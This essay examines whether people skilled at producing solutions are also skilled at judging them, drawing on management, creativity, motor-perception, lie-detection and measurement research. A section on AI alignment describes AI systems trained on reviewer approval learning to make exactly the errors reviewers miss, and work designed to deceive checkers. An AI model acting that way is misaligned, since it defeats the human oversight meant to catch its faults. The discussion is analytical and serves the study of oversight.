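# Whether people who are good at producing solutions are also good at judging them

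## The question and the distinctions it needs

Organisations regularly need people to check a plan before anyone acts on it, and sometimes to check the goals the plan serves. The natural candidates are people who have carried out plans well. For example, a hospital will probably ask a good surgeon to vet a new surgical procedure. This choice assumes that people who are good at producing something are also good at judging it, and often that they are good at judging whether it is worth producing.

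The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research in the United States, have written criteria for choosing the outside scientists who score grant applications. Under the NIH Center for Scientific Review's *Selection Criteria*, panel members must be recognised authorities and active scientists, and staff may look for them among successful grant applicants. Staff examine each candidate's funding, publications and review experience, and ask most candidates to serve first as temporary reviewers. The stated purpose of this trial is to see whether the person is objective and works well in a group. The criteria don't call for comparing a reviewer's past scores with how the projects turned out, which would directly test whether the person judges applications accurately.

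Some evidence suggests that success in one role can be a poor guide to success in the next, though it concerns managing rather than judging. Benson, Li and Shue (2019) examined almost 40,000 sales workers at 131 firms and found that the firms systematically promoted their best salespeople, who then became worse managers. NBER's *The Peter Principle Isn't Just Real, It's Costly* (2018), which summarizes an earlier version of the research covering 214 firms, reports that doubling a worker's sales credits raised the chance of promotion by 14.3 percent relative to the base rate. Among those promoted, a doubling of earlier sales was associated with a 7.5 percent decline in the sales of the new manager's subordinates.

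A firm that promotes a mediocre salesperson has presumably seen something else in that person, so the weak sellers who become managers are likely to be unusually promising managers. This can produce a negative relation between selling and managing among the promoted even if the two are unrelated in the workforce as a whole, so the relation doesn't show that selling well makes people manage badly. The same distortion can arise in any study of people who have already been selected, including expert reviewers.

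The question involves two abilities that need separate names. *Generation skill* is how well a person produces something that meets a stated aim, called the *target*. *Evaluation skill* is how accurately a person tells better from worse, measured against a standard outside that person.

Suppose a delivery firm employs planners to find the fastest driving route to each customer. To measure a planner's generation skill, the firm gives the planner 100 trips and counts how often nobody can find a faster route than the planner's. To measure evaluation skill, it gives the planner ten routes for each of 100 other trips and counts how often the planner picks the fastest. Drivers time the routes to establish the correct answers.

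The second score measures skill because it is checked against a stopwatch. A planner can be sure about a route, and persuade everyone in the office, and still be wrong. Driving time is a *known answer*, a standard for scoring judgements that does not depend on anyone's opinion. Poems and business ideas have no known answer, at least when someone has to judge them, so researchers often use a *consensus standard*, which scores a person's judgement by its agreement with a panel. *Divergent Thinking and Evaluative Skill* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) defines evaluative skill in creativity research as the ability to assess accurately how original or creative ideas are. A panel can be wrong too, so agreeing with it does not guarantee that a judgement is accurate.

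The last term is *correlation*, written r, a number from -1 to 1 that measures how closely two skills rise and fall together across people. If the planners who draw the best routes are also the best at picking out fast routes, and weak planners are weak at both, r is close to 1. If the better route-drawers tend to be worse at picking, r is negative. If r is zero, evaluation scores have no overall tendency to rise or fall as generation scores rise.

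### Whether checking is easier, and whether better doers check better

Whether a task's solutions are easy to check is a different question from whether people who are good at producing solutions are also good at judging them. Nearly anyone can check a finished sudoku, so one does not need to be good at sudoku to judge a solution. People sometimes mistake this fact about the task for an answer to whether the two skills are correlated.

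The *difficulty gap* is the difference between how hard a task is to do and how hard its result is to check. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives a range of examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and hardly any time to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. A new diet is harder to check than to propose. Anyone can suggest eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet did a population any good. There is no agreement on how far checking is easier in general. Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, holds that it is easier across many domains, while *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* rejects the general claim.

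All of this compares one activity with another and leaves open which people are good at either. *Why People Fail to Recognize Their Own Incompetence*, a psychology paper, argues that poor performers lack the expertise they would need to notice that their answers are wrong. If that is right, people who are weak at producing answers also tend to be weak at judging them, at least when the answers are their own. This could be true whether most people find the task easy or hard to check.

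Four planners at the delivery firm are enough to show that the difficulty gap and the correlation are independent. The scores below are invented.

| Planner | Generation score | Evaluation score | Generation score minus average (35) | Evaluation score minus average (70) | Product of the two differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 80 | -15 | +10 | -150 |
| Ben | 30 | 60 | -5 | -10 | +50 |
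| Carla | 40 | 60 | +5 | -10 | -50 |
| Dan | 50 | 80 | +15 | +10 | +150 |

All four people check routes better than they draw them, and their evaluation scores are 35 points higher on average. Yet the correlation between the two scores is exactly zero. To calculate it, one multiplies each person's distance above or below the average on one test by their distance on the other, adds up the products, and divides the total by a measure of how spread out the scores are, which brings it into the range from -1 to 1. Ana's product cancels Dan's and Ben's cancels Carla's, so the total is zero.

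If the same four evaluation scores are reassigned so that Ana and Ben get 60 and Carla and Dan get 80, the averages and the 35-point gap don't change, and everyone still evaluates solutions better than they produce them. But the correlation is now about 0.89. If Ana and Ben get the two 80s instead, it becomes -0.89. The size of the gap therefore doesn't determine the correlation.

Average scores can also change without changing the correlation. In the version where r is 0.89, suppose the firm switches to a harder checking test and everyone scores 45 points lower. Ana and Ben now get 15, Carla and Dan get 35, and all four score lower at checking than at producing solutions. The correlation is still 0.89, because subtracting the same number from every score leaves each person's distance from the average unchanged. The gap between two scores also depends heavily on which tests the firm chose.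 For example, picking the fastest of ten routes is harder than picking the faster of two, and a planner who guesses will be right about a tenth of the time instead of half.

The correlation is the figure that matters to a firm choosing its checkers. With the scores in the table, appointing the two best route-drawers, Carla and Dan, gives an average evaluation score of 70, and picking two people at random would also give 70 on average. Dan alone would be a good choice, but Ana, who draws the worst routes of the four, would be just as good. The correlation r misses this pattern, in which evaluation scores are high at both ends and low in the middle, because it measures only straight-line trends.

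Research on creativity makes a similar distinction. Silvia (2008), in *Discernment and creativity*, had 226 university students complete four tasks that called for many different ideas, and then asked them to choose their most creative ones. He asked separately whether people in general are discerning and whether some people are more discerning than others. How well a class chooses on average doesn't show how much its students differ. Even both answers together would not show whether the discerning students are also the inventive ones. Silvia also remarked that the enormous literature on producing ideas had overshadowed the evaluation of them.

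### Judging an attempt and judging a target

When Dan picks the fastest of ten routes, he is *judging an attempt*, which means deciding how well something meets a given target. Someone might also ask whether the vans should take the fastest route at all, since it might pass a school when children are arriving. That person is *judging a target*, which means deciding whether it would be good to meet it. Dan's score of 80 is no evidence of how well he would judge targets, because his test didn't require him to. The firm couldn't test this by timing more routes, because the question is whether driving time should decide the route.

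The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) reports that legal positivists, who long dominated the philosophy of law, conventionally hold that a law can be impeccably drafted and even-handedly administered and still be hideously unjust. The standard examples are slave law in the United States before the Civil War and apartheid law in South Africa. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller set out eight principles for governing through rules. The rules should be general, public, clear, coherent, stable and practicable, they should apply only to future conduct, and officials should follow them. A competent lawyer could check a statute that confines one race to certain districts against most of these principles without considering whether anyone should be confined.

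Fuller himself doubted that good form and bad purpose easily go together in law. He thought that even the worst regimes show "a certain hesitancy about writing cruelties, intolerances, and inhumanities into law", so that injustice is more likely where clear public rules are missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this link as tentative and controversial. If he was right, poor drafting or secrecy would be a warning sign about a law's purpose. But it would not follow that the people who draft laws best are also the best judges of what laws should aim at. That is a claim about which skills occur together in people, and it needs separate evidence because Fuller's claim is about which features occur together in laws.

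What counts as a target also depends on which aim we start from. The delivery firm wants fast routes because it wants to keep its customers. If keeping customers is the given aim, then "take the fastest route" is itself an attempt that someone can judge. Engineers have an established way of judging a target against a broader one. NASA's systems engineering guidance distinguishes verification, which shows that a product meets its written requirements, from validation, which shows that the product accomplishes its intended purpose where people will use it. Validation can reveal that a requirement was a mistake from the start, but it measures the product against what customers and other stakeholders expect and doesn't judge those expectations. An engineer who excels at validation has shown that she can judge an attempt against a broader target, but neither procedure requires her to judge whether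 the customer's purpose is a good one.

The distinction between choosing a target and hitting it goes back at least to Aristotle. In *The Intellectual Virtues*, the sixth book of his *Nicomachean Ethics*, he describes cleverness as the capacity to do what it takes to hit a target one has set. Cleverness deserves praise if the target is noble, and is mere ruthlessness if the target is bad. On his account, virtue makes people aim at the right target, and wickedness deceives them about where to aim. Prudence, his word for practical wisdom, requires cleverness, but people can be clever without being prudent. Aristotle was analysing what the virtues are, and he gives no indication of how often clever people in an actual population also choose good aims.

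Writers on AI safety have raised the same question about the people who may one day set the goals of powerful AI systems, since skill at making a system pursue a goal may differ from skill at noticing that the goal is bad. *How to specify an alignment target* (Juggins, 2025) describes a common division of the work into a technical problem for scientists and engineers and a political or philosophical one for "a different class of people". Juggins finds this division unsatisfying because some goals are easier to put into practice than others.

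Researchers can investigate whether good producers and good judges are different people. In some experiments, people produce ideas or pictures and also judge them, usually against a consensus standard. Other experiments use tasks with a known answer. For example, a researcher who has told some speakers to lie knows which statements are lies, and can score both the speakers and the listeners. Other studies examine professionals and students who produce work and assess the work of others. Nearly all of these tasks give people a target, so evidence about how well people judge the targets themselves has to come from research on goals, where the choice of an outside standard is open to dispute.

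## Why the two skills might go together or come apart

The delivery firm's best route-drawers might also be its best judges of routes, or they might judge no better than anyone else. Psychologists and AI researchers have offered reasons to expect either result. Each reason depends on assumptions that could be false, and each leads to a different prediction about when skill at producing solutions correlates strongly with skill at judging them. The correlation might hold for judging other people's work or only for judging one's own, and it might disappear when the material is unfamiliar.

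### Reasons to expect a positive correlation

The simplest reason to expect the two skills to go together is that both use the same knowledge. A route planner has to know which roads jam at five o'clock to draw a fast route, and she needs the same fact to notice that a colleague's route will get stuck. If planners differ mainly in how much of this they know, those who know more will do better at both tasks. The correlation between the two skills should then be high in a city where the planners have worked and much lower in one where none of them has driven. It should also hold when they judge other people's routes, as long as those routes go wrong in ways the planners know about.

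An experiment with athletes fits this account fairly well. Harrison, Giesel and Hesse (2023), in *Action Perception in Athletes*, showed pairs of short videos to 20 sprinters and 20 people who did not do athletics. Each pair showed the same athlete sprinting or walking, and participants had to decide whether the two videos were identical. The sprinters were more accurate, even with walking, which everyone does. Participants who said they had used one cue, the distance between the athlete's foot and a line on the track, did better than those who hadn't, and the sprinters gained more from it. In a second experiment, some non-sprinters saw only the lower half of the body, where the cue was, but still didn't reliably find it. Harrison and colleagues concluded that expertise helps indirectly, by making people better at finding and using informative cues. However, people with a good eye for movement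 may be more likely to take up sprinting. The task also required people only to notice a difference, which demands less than judging which of two starts was better.

The two skills may also go together because producing ideas involves judging them. *Sex influences the brain functional connectivity correlates of originality* describes a widely quoted model of creativity, "blind variation and selective retention", in which one unconscious process combines existing ideas into many new ones and another judges them, so that only the idea judged best reaches consciousness. *Use a Spoon as a Spade?* summarizes the Geneplore model, in which people also generate rough mental structures and then evaluate them. If either model is right, anyone who hands in a good idea has already rejected worse ones, and a poor judge would hand in worse ideas than a good judge even if both started with equally good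 ones.

Even if producing a solution involves choosing among drafts, skill at producing may correlate only weakly with skill at judging. Suppose a person's generation score is a × D + b × E, where D is how good their first drafts are, E is how well they choose among them, and a and b are weights. If D and E are uncorrelated and equally spread out across people, the correlation between the generation score and E is b / √(a² + b²). This is about 0.71 if drafting and choosing matter equally, and about 0.32 if drafting matters three times as much. It could be lower still if good drafters tend to be poor choosers.

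There is some reason to think that producing solutions and judging them are separate abilities. According to *A meta-analytical review of the impact of mindfulness on creativity*, researchers link generating ideas to implicit, associative thinking and evaluating them to explicit, analytic thinking. *Investigating age-related differences in semantic control mechanisms involved in creative cognition* makes a similar distinction between concepts that come up from memory and the deliberate control people use to select among them. So models that treat evaluation as part of generation also allow someone to be good at one part and bad at the other.

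The link between the two skills should also depend on how a study scores generation. In the alternative uses task, people list unusual uses for an everyday object. *Assessing the role of attentional inhibition and cognitive flexibility* reports that people who were better at ignoring distracting information had more original ideas, but not more ideas overall. The researchers suggest that originality depends partly on evaluating ideas along the way, while the number of ideas depends on spontaneous association. They did not measure spontaneous association directly. If they are right, evaluation skill should correlate more with the quality of people's ideas than with the quantity.

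The two skills could also go together because general ability raises both. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and quick reasoning should help with both drawing routes and comparing them. But this indirect link is weak unless general ability is strongly related to both skills. If general ability correlates at 0.5 with each skill and nothing else connects them, the correlation between the skills is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. That correlation should be about the same for unfamiliar material and should disappear among people of equal general ability. Memory research offers some support for the claim that general ability helps people produce solutions. In *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, patients with frontal brain damage who reasoned better about new problems also recalled more on both recall tests, and recall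 is a simple kind of production.

A more specific proposal for bodily skills is *common coding*, which holds that people represent the actions they plan and the events they perceive in the same format. *Theory of Event Coding (TEC) V2.0*, which sets out the best-known version, explains how this could happen. Someone who presses a piano key learns to connect the movement with its feel and sound, and can later start the movement by recalling those sensations. *How to Trick Your Opponent*, a review of deception in sport, says that if common coding is right, athletes should be better at perceiving and predicting movements they can make themselves. The review adds that this advantage could instead come from years of watching their sport.

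Casile's *Nonvisual motor training influences biological motion perception* describes an experiment that removed visual practice by blindfolding participants while they learned a new upper-body movement from spoken instructions and touch. Afterwards they were better at recognising that movement, and only that one, in displays that show a moving body as a few points of light. Those who performed the movement most accurately also recognised it best. This comes close to directly demonstrating that learning to do something can improve perception of it.

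People can recognise actions they have never been able to perform. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, tested eight people born without normal arms. These participants recognised mimed actions, such as playing the guitar, as efficiently as 27 other people. They had a disadvantage with arm movements, compared with leg movements, only when they saw points of light instead of a whole body. The motor system therefore seems to support recognition when viewing conditions are difficult. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that people whose faces have been paralysed since birth can also recognise expressions efficiently, though they may have developed unusually good vision to compensate.

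The classic evidence for common coding has also weakened. Janczyk, Giesen and colleagues (2022), in *Perception and action as viewed from the Theory of Event Coding*, repeated six well-known experiments with a planned 120 participants across four German laboratories, whereas the original studies had used between 8 and 18. The main effects appeared again but were considerably smaller. Moreover, an effect of acting on perceiving within one person doesn't show that people who act better perceive better. *Unconscious Effects of Action on Perception* also argues that the theory is hard to test because it is so flexible about when shared codes become active. Even if the theory is correct, it concerns movement and gives no reason to expect a successful grant applicant to be good at judging grants.

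### Reasons to expect a weak correlation

Someone who can't recall a street's name can often pick it out of a list. Producing a solution usually requires recalling its parts, while judging one may only require recognising that they are right. If different memory processes support recall and recognition, people could be good at one and bad at the other. *Drawings of real-world scenes during free recall* cites studies of brain damage and brain imaging that distinguish the two processes. Recall also makes extra demands on executive function, the mental control people use to search their memory. *Reliable detection and continuous monitoring of memory dysfunction in mild cognitive impairment* gives this as the reason people score lower on recall tests.

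Even if producing solutions is harder than judging them, the same people may be good at both. *Stop Worrying about Multiple-Choice* compared three answer formats for questions of fact and found that the format matters much less than people often suppose in explaining who scores well. Presumably this is because people must have learned a fact to recall or recognise it. Recall can be harder for everyone without much changing how people rank. Judging a new plan takes more than recognising a fact, though, so this evidence only partly applies.

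A stronger reason to expect a weak correlation is that producers choose their methods and judges don't. In the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a 2024 essay by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, one reader points out that a producer can stay within the part of a field she understands, while a judge has to deal with whatever other people send. For example, the reader says, writing code is often easier than checking someone else's. Similarly, a planner who understands only motorways could draw excellent motorway routes for years, but her record would be no guide to how well she can judge a colleague's route through back streets. If this argument is right, the correlation should be weaker where people's methods for solving the same problem vary more.

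Another reader replies that a good reviewer who can't follow something will ask for an explanation or a simpler version. This helps only when the reviewer knows she hasn't understood, not when she feels sure but has overlooked something. An examiner who must mark a script as it stands can't ask.

Skilled people may also act on knowledge that they can't state. A cyclist stays upright without being able to explain how. If judging requires explicit criteria, this kind of skill won't carry over to judging. But judging probably doesn't always require them, because a tennis player may see that a serve is bad without being able to explain what is wrong with it. So the argument applies best to jobs such as peer review, where the judge has to give reasons. Harrison and colleagues' experiment gives it little support, since the people who could name a useful cue were also the more accurate judges.

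Finally, people may judge their own work differently from other people's. Suppose a planner wrongly believes that a bridge is open. She plans a van's route across it, then approves the route when she checks it, because the belief that caused the mistake also keeps her from noticing it. A colleague who knows the bridge is closed would catch the error. But only the planner knows which parts of the route she guessed at.

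Having people judge their own work also creates a correlation between the two scores that doesn't reflect how well they judge. Suppose Ana and Dan, from the invented scores above, each declare that all their own routes are the fastest. Ana is right on 20 trips in 100 and Dan on 50, because those are their generation scores. Dan looks like the better judge, although neither has checked anything. Self-assessments, such as those Kruger and Dunning collected, are therefore weak evidence about who would judge other people's work well.

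### The debate over whether evaluation is easier than generation

AI researchers have argued at length about whether judging work is much easier than producing it. Some of them hope to have AI systems do much of the research on AI alignment, the problem of making such systems do what people want. If judging is much easier, people could supervise research that they couldn't have produced.

Leike makes the fullest case that judging a solution is easier than producing one in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He notes that spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and shoppers can compare phones they couldn't build. He also gives the example of paper reviews at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. He estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and its four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Separate committees still agree on whether to accept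 a paper 77 percent of the time. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another AI researcher, says a paper takes him months or years to write and a couple of hours to judge.

The 77 percent agreement is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 percent of the time, mostly on rejections. Agreement also measures only consensus, and both committees could be wrong. Leike's figures do support a more modest claim, that reviewers can learn something from a few hours of reading about whether a paper meets the conference's standards.

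Wentworth thinks that checking is usually hard. He expects that if he researched almost any object in his house, such as the fridge, he would find avoidable faults he had never thought to look for. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't notice. He also describes a product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. When it fails, a worker may not be able to tell whether his own part was at fault.

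One commenter replies that Wentworth has shown that checking is hard, but not that it is harder than producing something of the same complexity. A buyer who misses a fault in a fridge would presumably have more trouble building a better one. The reply seems right about the comparison, but it is less reassuring to anyone who has to rely on the check, because a person can be better at checking than at producing and still miss an important fault.

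*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the argument against relying on human checks more precise. It covers tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Training an AI system to win reviewers' approval concentrates its errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. For example, a reviewer who catches nine kinds of flaw out of ten will catch nothing if the producer has learned to make only the tenth kind. The paper also notes that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves. A panel of them would have rated anyone who doubted it a poor judge.

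Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, argues that finding a security hole in a program can be extremely hard, but confirming one that somebody has pointed out is usually easy. Reviewers could therefore use assistants that search for flaws, and Leike reports that a model that criticised written work helped people find 50 percent more flaws. But confirming one flaw doesn't show that there are no others. Leike acknowledges that work designed to deceive may be much harder to check, and that rewriting suspicious code could be easier than finding what someone has hidden in it. In a later essay, *Alignment is not solved*, he is more optimistic overall but reports little progress on hard tasks that lack clear criteria.

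Whoever is right, the planners' scores show that the size of the difficulty gap doesn't determine who judges best. The debate still matters to someone recruiting reviewers, because it affects whether people who can't write good papers are worth considering. The difficulty of checking constrains the correlation only at the extremes. If everyone checks perfectly, evaluation skill doesn't vary, so it can't correlate with anything. If everyone is guessing, their scores differ only by luck, and r will be close to zero.

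Leike argues that researchers will be able to follow the work of a human-level AI researcher because alignment is their own field. This shared-knowledge argument is a claim about who can judge, so it needs evidence about people. Some related evidence exists for AI models. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) found in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* that language models that are better at producing responses people prefer also tend to be better at judging responses. But models probably differ in general ability far more than qualified candidates for a job do, so the link could be much weaker in people.

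The comparison with mathematical proofs has the same limit. Leike notes that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. Roughly, this means that some problems in NP, the class whose solutions a computer can check quickly, can't be solved quickly. Wentworth objects that choosing the best fridge isn't in NP, because he couldn't write down a test for what is best by his own long-term values. Another commenter replies that the choice isn't a computational problem until somebody defines what counts as a solution.

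Even where the comparison with complexity theory works, it concerns the number of steps a computer needs, not differences between people. Suppose every mathematician needs a year to find a certain proof and a day to check it. This is equally true of the best and the worst referees, so we can't use it to tell them apart. If the proof is written in a formal language, a simple program can check each step, and it hardly matters who runs the program. But a referee checking an ordinary written proof has to fill in steps that the author left out. Complexity theory can't establish whether people who find many proofs are especially good at that.

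### What each account predicts

| Account | Size of the correlation | Own or others' work | Familiar or unfamiliar material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared knowledge | High | Both | Much lower on unfamiliar material |
| Evaluation as part of generation | Positive, and higher for quality of output than for quantity | Strongest for one's own drafts | No clear difference |
| General ability | Modest, and lower among people of similar ability | Both | About the same |
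| Common coding | Positive for bodily movement only | Both, if the judge can make the movement | Mainly movements the judge can make |
| Recall differs from recognition | Weaker | No clear difference | Applies only to material the person has learned |
| Producers stay on familiar ground | Weak where methods vary | Weak for others' work | Weakest when others use unfamiliar methods |
| Knowledge people can't state | Weak when judges must give reasons | No clear difference | No clear difference |
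| People judge their own work differently | Depends on whose work it is | Results for one need not hold for the other | No clear difference |
| Evaluation is easier than generation | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |

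## How the correlation is measured and what its size means

To find out whether good producers are also good judges, researchers have to score the same people on both skills. The simplest design uses a separate test for each. The delivery firm could have every planner draw routes for the same 100 trips, then have them all judge the same set of routes from another firm. That way, nobody's judging score would depend on how good their own routes were.

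Each person also has to make several attempts. *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* analyses more than 45,000 judgements of whether speakers were lying, with several messages from each speaker. Some messages were easier to classify than others, mostly depending on whether they were true, but speakers did not differ overall in how easy they were to classify. With only one message per speaker, differences between messages could easily have looked like differences in skill at lying.

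### Noisy tests

Every test score is partly luck. A planner may happen to get trips through her own neighbourhood, or guess well. The *reliability* of a test is how far it gives the same person the same score when she takes it again. Nimon, Zientek and Henson (2012), in *The assumption of a reliable instrument and other pitfalls to avoid*, define it as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. If luck on one test is unrelated to luck on the other, it makes the correlation look weaker than it is:

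observed r = true r × √(reliability of the generation test × reliability of the evaluation test)

Schmidt and Hunter (1999), in *Theory Testing and Measurement Error*, imagine two researchers who each test 3,000 people on the same two abilities. One uses tests with a reliability of 0.9 and finds a correlation of 0.45, while the other uses tests with a reliability of 0.6 and finds 0.30. After correcting for reliability, both results point to a true correlation of 0.50.

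A meta-analysis of creativity experiments puts the correlation between the two skills at 0.13. If the generation tests had a reliability of 0.7 and the evaluation tests 0.5, the correlation corrected for measurement error would be 0.13 / √(0.7 × 0.5), or about 0.22. A true correlation of 0.50 would have appeared as about 0.30 on the same tests, so this much measurement error could make a weak relation look weaker but could not reduce a strong one to 0.13.

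The correction can also produce too high a figure. Nimon and colleagues point out that errors on two tests may be related, for example because people took both on the same occasion. Someone who slept badly will do worse than usual at both producing and judging. Suppose the true correlation is 0.50 and both tests have a reliability of 0.8. If the errors are unrelated, the observed r will be 0.40. If the errors correlate at 0.5, they add 0.10, so the observed r already equals the true correlation, and correcting it raises it to 0.625. In one of Nimon and colleagues' examples, which uses average scores on an American college admissions test, the corrected correlation is 1.33, which is impossible. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving the two tests on different days.

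Some judging tests are too noisy for any statistical correction to make their results usable. In *The reliability of lie detection performance* (2009), university students watched video clips in two sessions a week apart and tried to pick out the liars. Their accuracy was highly consistent across sessions when the clips showed children answering yes-or-no questions about a transgression, but when the clips showed adults giving true or invented accounts, accuracy in one session did not significantly predict accuracy in the other. If researchers used the clips of adults to test whether good liars are good lie detectors, they would probably find a correlation near zero even if the two abilities were related.

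### Samples of experts

Studies of professionals often include only people who are already good at producing something. This lowers the correlation, because generation skill varies less among them while most of the other influences on evaluation skill vary as much as before. Statisticians call this *restriction of range*. If an organisation has selected people on their generation scores, the correlation among them is

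r among those selected = u × r / √(1 − (1 − u²) × r²)

Here r is the correlation in the whole population, and u is the standard deviation of generation scores among those selected divided by the standard deviation in the population. The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their average. Hunter, Schmidt and Le give an equivalent formula in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*. If r is 0.50 and selection halves the standard deviation, the correlation falls to 0.25 / √0.8125, or about 0.28.

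*Direct Selection* illustrates the effect with the scores of several hundred people who took two American college admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT. The correlation between the tests was 0.66 in the full sample and 0.43 among people who scored above 1200 on the SAT, whose SAT scores were about half as spread out. Applying the formula in reverse to 0.43 gives 0.68, close to the actual 0.66. Among people with high scores on both tests, the correlation was only 0.25. Grant reviewers may be more like this last group, since the NIH considers both research record and reviewing experience when choosing them.

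Noise and selection can both lower the same correlation. *Estimating Operational Validity Under Incidental Range Restriction* (Brown, Oswald and Converse, 2017) gives an example in which a selection test correlates 0.30 with job performance among the people selected, and selection has halved the spread of test scores. Correcting for selection alone raises the correlation to 0.53. If the measure of job performance also has a reliability of 0.60, correcting for that noise as well raises the correlation to 0.64.

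Such large corrections depend on assumptions that researchers often can't check. *Predictive validities* (2009) lists them and argues that the results can't be trusted until the assumptions are tested. One assumption is that the relation follows a straight line across the whole range. That would be false for the four planners in the first table, whose evaluation scores were high at both ends of the range and low in the middle. Hunter and colleagues show that the usual correction is too small when an organisation selected people indirectly, for example by grades and letters of recommendation instead of the test itself. They estimate that earlier meta-analyses had understated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance by about 25 percent for this reason.

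*Predictive validities* suggests avoiding the correction in university admissions by testing a random sample of applicants and admitting them all, whatever they score. A study of producing and judging can test a random sample more cheaply, because it can give people both tests without admitting or hiring them.

The corrected figure isn't always the most useful one. A journal that chooses referees only from established scientists needs to know the correlation among established scientists, even if it is much lower than in the population. The corrected figure matters if the journal is also considering people who have never published.

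### Standards that reward conformity

A consensus standard can distort the correlation even if both tests are reliable and the sample is broad. In *Bias in consensus scoring, with examples from ability emotional intelligence tests*, Barchard and Russell describe two ways to score a question about which emotion a face expresses. In proportion scoring, an answer chosen by 60 percent of people scores 0.60 and one chosen by 5 percent scores 0.05. In mode scoring, the most popular answer scores 1 and the others score 0. They show that mode scoring is biased against smaller subgroups. For example, if 70 respondents come from one country and 30 from another, and the two groups read a face differently, the 30 will be marked wrong even if they read it correctly.

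Majorities are sometimes wrong on questions that have a known answer. *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (Koriat, 2012) paired people who never interacted and used the more confident person's answer. This worked well when most people were right. But confidence depended on how widely others shared an answer rather than on its accuracy, so when most people were wrong, this method led to worse decisions than following the better individual. A consensus standard would have counted the majority's errors as correct and made the confident people look like good judges.

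Using one panel to score both tests can also create a correlation. People who share the panel's taste will tend to write poems it likes and prefer the poems it prefers, while people with unusual taste will do badly at both, even if later readers come to agree with them. The correlation then partly measures how closely people's taste matches the panel's. Using a separate panel for each test helps only if the panels have different tastes, so it is better to score against a known answer wherever one exists.

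### A tendency to say yes

Scores can still be distorted when the right answer is known, because some judges say yes more readily than others. Suppose 80 of 100 statements are true. A judge who calls 90 percent of statements true, regardless of what she hears, will correctly judge 72 of the true statements and 2 of the lies, for a score of 74 percent. A judge who can tell true statements from lies, and gets 70 percent of each right, scores only 70 percent.

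*Signal detection theory* separates skill from this kind of bias. Wright, Berry and Bird (2013), in *Deceptively simple*, apply it to lying. A *hit* is a lie that the judge calls a lie, and a *false alarm* is a true statement that the judge calls a lie. The measure of skill, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), and the measure of bias, C, are

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

C = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

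The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The credulous judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 0.1, so her d′ is zero and her C is 1.28. The other judge has a hit rate of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3, which give a d′ of 1.05 and a C of zero. A positive C means a judge is reluctant to call anything a lie. Wright and colleagues describe the signs the other way round, but their results fit the formula, because their judges called slightly less than half of the statements true and the average C was slightly negative.

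*Accuracy of deception judgments*, a meta-analysis, reports that people correctly classify 47 percent of lies and 61 percent of truths. Those rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.20, which is only a little better than guessing, and a C of about 0.18, which indicates a lean towards belief. Judges seem to differ much more in bias than in skill. In the analysis of 45,000 judgements, differences between judges explained 12 percent of the variation in whether they answered "lie" or "truth", but less than 0.01 percent of the variation in whether they were right. If most of the statements in a test are true, a judge's percentage correct may therefore mainly reflect how trusting they are.

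Researchers can reduce the problem by using equal numbers of lies and truths, or by asking people to choose the best of several options, as the delivery firm does with its ten routes. Signal detection measures still need a standard for what counts as a hit. If that standard is a panel's consensus, d′ measures only how well someone makes the same distinctions as the panel.

Wright and colleagues also use d′ to score the speakers. A speaker's d′ is how well listeners can distinguish her lies from her true statements, so a good liar has a low one. The correlation between people's d′ as speakers and as listeners was -0.35, which means that better liars tended to be better lie detectors.

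### Round-robin designs

The speakers and listeners in that experiment were the same 51 people, in groups of five or six. Each person first filled in a survey of opinions. In each round, one member of the group spoke for about 20 seconds, either defending a real opinion or pretending to hold the opposite one, and the others judged whether the speaker was sincere. In a *round-robin* design like this one, everyone in a group produces something and judges what everyone else produces. People can interact, and each gets a score for producing and a score for judging from one session, but those scores depend on who else is in the group.

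Suppose Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan act out emotions for one another and are all equally easy to read. Ana recognises 80 percent of the emotions she sees, and the others recognise 50 percent. Ben, Carla and Dan therefore read Ana correctly 50 percent of the time. The other three each have Ana in their audience, so they are read correctly 60 percent of the time, the average of 80, 50 and 50. Ana is the best judge, but she appears to be the worst actor only because she can't judge herself. If the four had been telling and detecting lies instead, Ana's lies would have been caught least often, and she would have appeared to be the best liar.

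Pooling the scores from many randomly formed groups should cancel this distortion on average, because a group with a strong judge has higher average scores in both roles. But a single study may have only a few groups. *The Relationship Between Displaying and Perceiving Nonverbal Cues of Affect* (Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010), a meta-analysis of research on emotions, found that results varied more among round-robin studies whose statistics did not account for how people's scores depend on one another.

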